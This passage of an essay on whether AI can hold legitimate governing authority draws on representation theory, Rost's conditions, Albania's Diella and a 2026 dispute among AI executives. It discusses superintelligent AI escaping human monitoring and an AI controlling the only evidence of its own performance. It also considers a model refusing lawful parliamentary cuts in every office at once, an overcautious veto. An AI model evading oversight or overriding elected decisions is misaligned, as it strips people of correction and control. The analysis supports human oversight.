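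Politicians also behave better when they want something from voters, and people often misjudge them. But voters can usually judge a candidate on decades of conduct, including conduct toward people who had no reason to think the candidate would run for office. Voters also know roughly what people tend to want. And if one member of a parliament in 20 is dishonest, the others can outvote that member, while a government that relies on a single model has no other members to outvote it.

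Mansbridge herself would keep some sanctions. She describes selection as the core of the relationship and sanctions as its periphery, and says that real relationships always mix the two. If people know much less about an AI's dispositions than about a politician's, they should monitor the AI more closely and have an easier way to remove it.

### Central banks, courts and trustees

Perhaps an AI doesn't need to be a representative, because democracies already give a good deal of power to unelected officials. Central bankers set interest rates, and constitutional judges strike down laws. Tony Rost (2026), in *Evaluating Bounded Superintelligent Authority in Multi-Level Governance*, argues that such arrangements work because whoever delegates the power can monitor the body that receives it, judge its performance and revoke its power.

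Overseeing a central bank doesn't require much expertise. Suppose parliament tells the bank to keep inflation near 2%. Few MPs could follow the bank's economic models, but everyone can see when inflation reaches 9%, and a separate statistics office publishes the figure. Parliament can then question the governor, appoint someone else when the term ends or change the law.

Courts fit this account less easily, so they are more useful to someone who wants to give power to an AI. Judges have no target to hit, and governments usually can't dismiss them for unpopular rulings. But judges publish their reasons, which Mansbridge treats as a form of accountability with one-way explanation. Other judges can dissent, and lawyers can show where the reasoning fails. If a court misreads an ordinary law, parliament can rewrite it. Overturning a constitutional ruling is much harder, and people accept that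 partly because courts can decide only cases that others bring.

The benefit agency's software could meet the central bank's standard if Parliament decided how much worse a wrongful refusal is than a wrongful payment, an outside auditor measured both, and the agency kept enough staff to manage without the software. An AI given the job of "improving welfare policy" would have a much weaker claim to legitimacy, because it would have neither a target that others could measure nor the limits placed on a court.

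Fiduciary theory would allow delegation without any choice by the people affected. A fiduciary is someone who must use power for another person's benefit, such as a trustee who looks after a child's inheritance. The child didn't choose the trustee and may not understand investments, but the trustee still has authority over the money. The legal theorist Evan Fox-Decent argues that the state's authority over its people comes from a fiduciary relationship. Rost thinks this theory accommodates an AI with limited governing powers more easily than the others do, because it requires only that the AI act in people's interests and that someone can end the arrangement.

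An AI would be poorly suited to being a trustee, though, because a trustee who steals the inheritance has to repay it, and an AI has nothing to repay it with. A human trustee could use an AI to choose the investments, but would still have to answer for any money the AI lost. The same arrangement suits the benefit agency, which can use software to serve claimants but keeps its duty of loyalty to them. That duty includes checking whether the software supplier's interests differ from the claimants'.

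### When the agent is far more capable than its principal

Rost argues that all of these arrangements assume governors and governed have roughly comparable minds. If an AI became far more capable than any person or institution, it would understand its principal much better than the principal understood it. Parliament would then be unable to monitor it or judge its work. Raz's service conception of authority would face the same problem, because people would have to judge the AI's record before they could know that it served them well.

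To test this, Rost sets six conditions for governing authority: legitimacy, accountability, the ability to correct or shut down the system, freedom from domination, limits on its scope, and institutions that resist decay. An AI far more capable than people fails four. Rost thinks better design could fix two of these failures, but the other two would need new political theory. People who can't follow the AI's reasons can't judge whether those reasons justify its power, and if they are permanently less capable than the AI, they may never have enough control over it to be free of domination.

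Rost considers a proposal inadequate if it fails any one of six conditions, but accepts that existing unelected institutions don't satisfy all six perfectly. The verdict is less decisive than it sounds, because a constitutional court might fail too. The argument that capability undermines monitoring is more useful, though it seems right for only some decisions.

Officials can probably check software's decisions on benefit claims without matching its abilities, because the difficulty of each claim is limited. Two experienced officials can take 400 claims, phone the claimants and work out the answers themselves. Many tasks are also easier to check than to do. Someone who could never solve a sudoku can see in a minute whether a solution is right.

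Rost's argument is much stronger when the results are slow or impossible to observe. Suppose an AI recommends that parliament cut pensions now to prevent a crisis in 30 years. If parliament cuts them and no crisis comes, nobody will know whether the cut prevented it. Human economists give advice like this too, but parliament can ask rival economists to check their reasoning. If none of them can follow the AI's reasoning, parliament can't check its advice this way. A second AI from another company might well find mistakes, but two systems trained on similar data could share a mistake that no person would notice.

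Taking power away doesn't in itself require intelligence. Voters who know nothing about monetary policy can elect a government that abolishes the central bank. The hard parts are knowing when to do it and making sure the system can't prevent it. Rost sensibly requires that using the override not depend on abilities the people in charge lack. An emergency switch would fail this condition if officials had to ask the AI whether it was safe to use.

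The trustee example shows why the size of the gap matters. Children can't monitor their trustees, but other adults can, and a court can replace a trustee who cheats. If an AI outstripped everybody, nobody could monitor it this way. Rost also finds that safeguards that normally work separately could then fail together. An auditor, a judge and a minister may make different mistakes about a central bank, but if none of them can understand an AI, they may all rely on the AI's own account of its work.

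Whether an AI should be given authority depends on the task as well as on the AI. A very capable system could safely make decisions that people can check independently. Even a less capable system could be dangerous if it controlled the only evidence of its performance.

### Whose delegate the AI is

An ordinary delegate knows who the principal is. This is less clear for a model that decides benefit claims, because a company trained it, an agency uses it and citizens live with the results, and each of them controls different things.

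| | Company | Agency | Citizens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the model | Builds it | Picks from what is on sale | Only through elections |
| Changing how it behaves | Trains and updates it | Writes its instructions | Only through elections, complaints or court cases |
| Removing it | Can stop supplying it | Can stop using it | Only through elections or court cases |
| Has to answer to | Owners, customers and regulators | Minister, parliament and courts | Nobody |

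Suppose a benefits agency instructs an AI model to give claimants the benefit of the doubt, and the company that makes the model then releases an update that makes it more likely to count transfers from relatives against them. The agency's instructions haven't changed, but 500 more people lose their benefits. The agency had the legal power to decide, so the model is legally its delegate, and the agency should answer for those decisions. But in practice the company made the choice that led to them, probably without this agency in mind.

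A political party has some of the same influence over its politicians. It selects them, trains them and tells them how to vote. But voters know which party they are voting for, and an MP who thinks the party is wrong can defy it or leave, whereas a model can't leave the company that updates it. The political scientists Ruth Grant and Robert Keohane list several ways to hold unelected bodies to account, including markets, funding, courts and reputation. Markets make an AI company answerable to its customers and investors. Anthropic, for example, became a public company in November 2026, according to Mills (2026), in *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*. Benefit claimants are not an AI company's customers, and most are not its investors.

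Elected politicians could take back some of the company's influence by making the important choices themselves. Rymon (2025), in *Of the People, By the Algorithm*, expects representatives to become architects of automated systems, overseeing how a disputed idea such as fairness is turned into numbers a program can use. A parliamentary committee could do this by setting the agency's cut-off and requiring its approval for any update that moved it. Rymon also warns that politicians may distort the evidence to suit their goals when they design such systems, so the committee's choices would need to be public.

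A more radical answer is to make each citizen a principal. Lechterman describes a proposal by the physicist César Hidalgo to give everyone a personal bot that learns its owner's views and negotiates laws with everyone else's bots. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Be Your Personal Political Proxy* (2025) argues for something similar. A proxy could vote on hundreds of questions its owner has no time to read about, and ask the owner when it wasn't sure. People who rarely vote now would have more say, provided everyone had equal access to a proxy.

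But proxies could get a result wrong even if each one was usually right. Suppose 52% of people favour a change in the benefit rules. If proxies misread one supporter in ten and one opponent in ten, the change still wins with 51.6%. If they misread one supporter in ten but no opponents, it gets only 46.8% and loses. AI Frontiers gives the example of proxies that favour the views of the company that built them, and a company could build such proxies unintentionally. The article also raises the concern that people would lose the habit of forming political views. Barber thought people formed such views by taking part in politics.

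Lechterman also discusses "data democracy", the writer Jamie Susskind's idea that a central system could use people's purchases, travel and internet use to infer what they want. People would supply data to this system rather than instruct it as principals. What they do online often reflects habits they would like to break, and they would have no opportunity to correct the system's mistakes about what they want.

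### Albania's virtual minister

In September 2025, Albania's government announced that Diella, an AI avatar it called a minister, would choose the winners of all public supply contracts, which are worth more than a billion dollars a year (Livermore, The Regulatory Review). The government wanted to remove corruption and bias by taking discretion away from people.

Albania's "virtual minister" is not legally a minister. The president's decrees made the prime minister responsible for setting it up and running it, according to JavaNews.al's *Nuk është funksionar, por platformë AI* (2026). Thirty-nine opposition MPs asked the Constitutional Court to annul those provisions, arguing that the president had created a new kind of ministry with no basis in the constitution or any law.

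On 8 October 2026, Albania's Constitutional Court rejected the opposition's request to overturn Diella's appointment. The court said that using AI cannot create, expand, transfer or replace public powers, responsibilities or accountability (Albanian Daily News, *Albania’s Constitutional Court Rejects Opposition Bid to Overturn ‘Diella’ Appointment*, 2026). Its full reasoning, published a month later, described Diella as a platform for processing data in public procurement. The court found that Diella has no legal personality, so the rules on who may become a minister and what other posts a minister may hold don't apply to it (Zëri, *Kushtetuesja rrëzon kërkesën për shfuqizimin e dekreteve për ministren virtuale*, 2026). If AI can't transfer public powers, the power to award contracts presumably stays with the officials and public bodies that had it before.

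The court held that the decrees concerned one prime minister and set no general rules, so they couldn't be challenged in this way. It also held that the MPs had no standing to bring a dispute over powers between state institutions. It didn't rule that the arrangement was constitutional. Two judges, Marsida Xhaferllari and Asim Vokshi, dissented and would have annulled the provisions.

In Rehfeld's terms, the relevant audience declined to accept Diella as an official. Diella has at most what Pitkin calls symbolic representation. This legal answer is reassuring because Albanians know that the prime minister is responsible, but it doesn't settle who would decide in practice. If officials signed whatever the software recommended, they would hold the power in law, but whoever built and configured the software would exercise it.

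Albanians have reason to care who decides what Diella looks for. Gazeta Telegraf's *Pengmarrje dhe ryshfete në kuti vere/ Media evropiane* relays a report by the Organized Crime and Corruption Reporting Project, a network of journalists, that prosecutors are investigating the state agency that developed Diella. 24 Orë's *OCCRP* says that the investigation concerns rigged tenders and cooperation with a criminal group. An investigation isn't a conviction, but even if nobody has tampered with Diella, the people who decide what it looks for could take bribes, which an AI can't do.

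Procurement seems to have changed less than the announcement promised. The economy minister, Delina Ibrahimaj, has been describing AI in procurement as still to come. *Inteligjenca artificiale në prokurimet publike, ministrja Ibrahimaj*, from the government's Media and Information Agency, gives her target as autumn of next year, while a headline in Abc News' *Fondet do gjurmohen nga tenderi te fiskalizimi”, Ibrahimaj* puts the start within the autumn. On 17 November 2026, Diella presented a reform of centralised purchasing in a video message, as JavaNews.al's *Më pak burokraci* (2026) reports. Presenting a policy is part of a minister's job, but a human minister could also be questioned about it in parliament and resign if it failed.

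### The same model in every office

Livermore thought Albanian procurement might be a defensible use of algorithms, because the country has a recognised corruption problem and matching bids to requirements looks like a technical task. But he pointed out that contracts also spread political power. Giving contracts to firms in a newly established community can help bring that community into political life, and software might not be able to distinguish this from an official corruptly giving a contract to a cousin. A governing coalition that controlled the software could also cut off money to groups that might challenge the coalition.

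Theories of delegation usually treat a perfectly obedient agent as the ideal, whereas Livermore wants officials to be able to resist even an elected government. He reserves the word "algocracy" for algorithms that support institutions where people can still argue and refuse, and calls government without such resistance "algoarchy". In his view, "a legion of isolated workers in cubicles clicking 'approve'" wouldn't prevent algoarchy.

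Suppose a minister orders the benefit agency to stop paying people who live in districts that voted for the opposition. If 1,000 officials have to carry out the order, and each independently has a 1% chance of refusing and telling a journalist, at least one almost certainly will. (The chance that none does is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.004%.) If one model does all the work and has the same 1% chance of doing so, the order will probably go through unnoticed.

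A developer could train the model to refuse unlawful orders every time, which would make it more reliable than officials who are afraid to refuse. Livermore's claim that an algorithm always carries out its orders is therefore too strong. But the company would then decide which orders count as unlawful. If the model wrongly refused to apply a harsh but lawful cut passed by parliament, it would refuse in every office at once, and the company would have vetoed an elected legislature, which one stubborn official can't do. A public body could write the rules on refusal instead, and a court could settle doubtful cases, but a single judgement would still replace those of many officials.

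Using one model everywhere also makes its mistakes harder to escape. If five landlords each use software that rejects 10% of good tenants, and the programs make independent mistakes, all five reject only one good tenant in 100,000. If they use the same model and it judges each tenant the same way every time, they all reject one in ten. An audit of any one landlord would find the same 10% error rate in both cases. Correcting a fault in a shared model corrects it for everybody, but someone has to find the fault first. Rejected tenants help find it when other landlords accept them and they can show that the first landlord was wrong.

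An appeal could fail in the same way. If the agency, the tribunal and the auditor all used one company's model, a claimant might go through all three without getting an independent review. Governments could require the bodies that check a system to use a different company's model, or no model at all.

### The November 2026 dispute

In late November 2026 the heads of several AI companies argued in public about how much power people should hand to AI. The argument began when Mills (2026) reported for Axios, in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, that some Anthropic employees had come to agree that humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems. According to Mills, they reason that once AI can demonstrably prevent disasters or cure diseases better than anyone, it would be irrational or even unethical to refuse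 it that authority. They compare this to self-driving cars, which they think people should use once the cars are safer than human drivers.

Mills also collected past remarks by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who said in a February interview that "we really want to turn it over" to AI when a decision is "life-critical". But Amodei also expects people will often want "to stay in charge", even if they make worse decisions than AI would.

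Rival executives had already spoken against a handover, without naming Anthropic. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote, "We should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI." OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said, "I want people to have the agency over the future." Dean Ball, also of OpenAI, told Axios that expecting a handover is extremely common among people who work on AI safety, and added, "People don't always think it's good. Some people do."

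Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. He wrote that AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes" and that society should never give up "legitimacy or self-determination" for efficiency or security (Castro, 2026, *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*). He distinguished governing from tasks such as driving a car, designing a cancer drug or writing software, for which he thinks more automation is often desirable. He also accused rivals of "vibes-based commercial and political positioning", meaning that they repeat slogans about human control without building anything different.

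Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, agreed with him about the slogans, Constantin (2026) reports in *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’ to AI*. Axios stood by its story, and The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) noted that Amodei's post didn't address his earlier remarks.

The two sides seem to agree about government itself. Amodei called handing governance to AI "a terrible idea", and Altman had earlier that month used the same words about a gradual handover of society's future. Their companies sell systems that do more and more without people. The remaining dispute is over where a task ends and governing begins, and Amodei's examples avoid the difficult cases. Someone who gets into a self-driving car has mostly chosen the risk for themselves, though pedestrians haven't. A hospital system that decides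 who gets the last intensive-care bed is also "life-critical", but it chooses between patients, and somebody has to decide how much a patient's age should count.

Amodei's distinction between completing a task and governing is more useful if it depends on who sets the aim rather than how much work the AI does. The benefit agency's software could decide every claim and still be completing a task, as long as parliament had set the cut-off and could change it. An AI that only advised on the cut-off would be closer to governing if nobody ever rejected its advice.

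Anthropic told Axios that it trains its model, Claude, not to undermine human oversight. According to *Claude's new constitution* (January 2026), which Anthropic uses in training, Claude should generally put safety, meaning not undermining appropriate oversight, before its other aims during the present phase of AI development. The reason given is that current models may be mistaken or have flawed values. This is a sensible response to the uncertainty that METR describes, because a model with unnoticed bad values will do less damage if people can still correct it.

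But that reason is about the risk of error, so it would weaken if people could verify that a model's judgement and values were good, while Amodei's appeal to self-determination would still apply. Lechterman asks what could justify that appeal by imagining an "algocrat", an AI that governs by its own judgement of justice and does so better than any parliament. People who value democracy only for its results would have to accept the algocrat, and might have a duty to install it. Others value democracy because it doesn't rank some people above the rest. Lechterman doubts that this gives them a reason to reject the algocrat, because it wouldn't be a member of society and wouldn't claim a superior's privileges.

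The remaining argument Lechterman considers is that people would feel like strangers in a society they hadn't made themselves, however well it treated them. Nobody knows how much this feeling should count, and many people might accept it in return for a large reduction in injustice. But the argument from equality may be stronger than Lechterman allows, because some members of society would have to train the algocrat, own its computers and approve its updates, and they would have far more power than anyone else.
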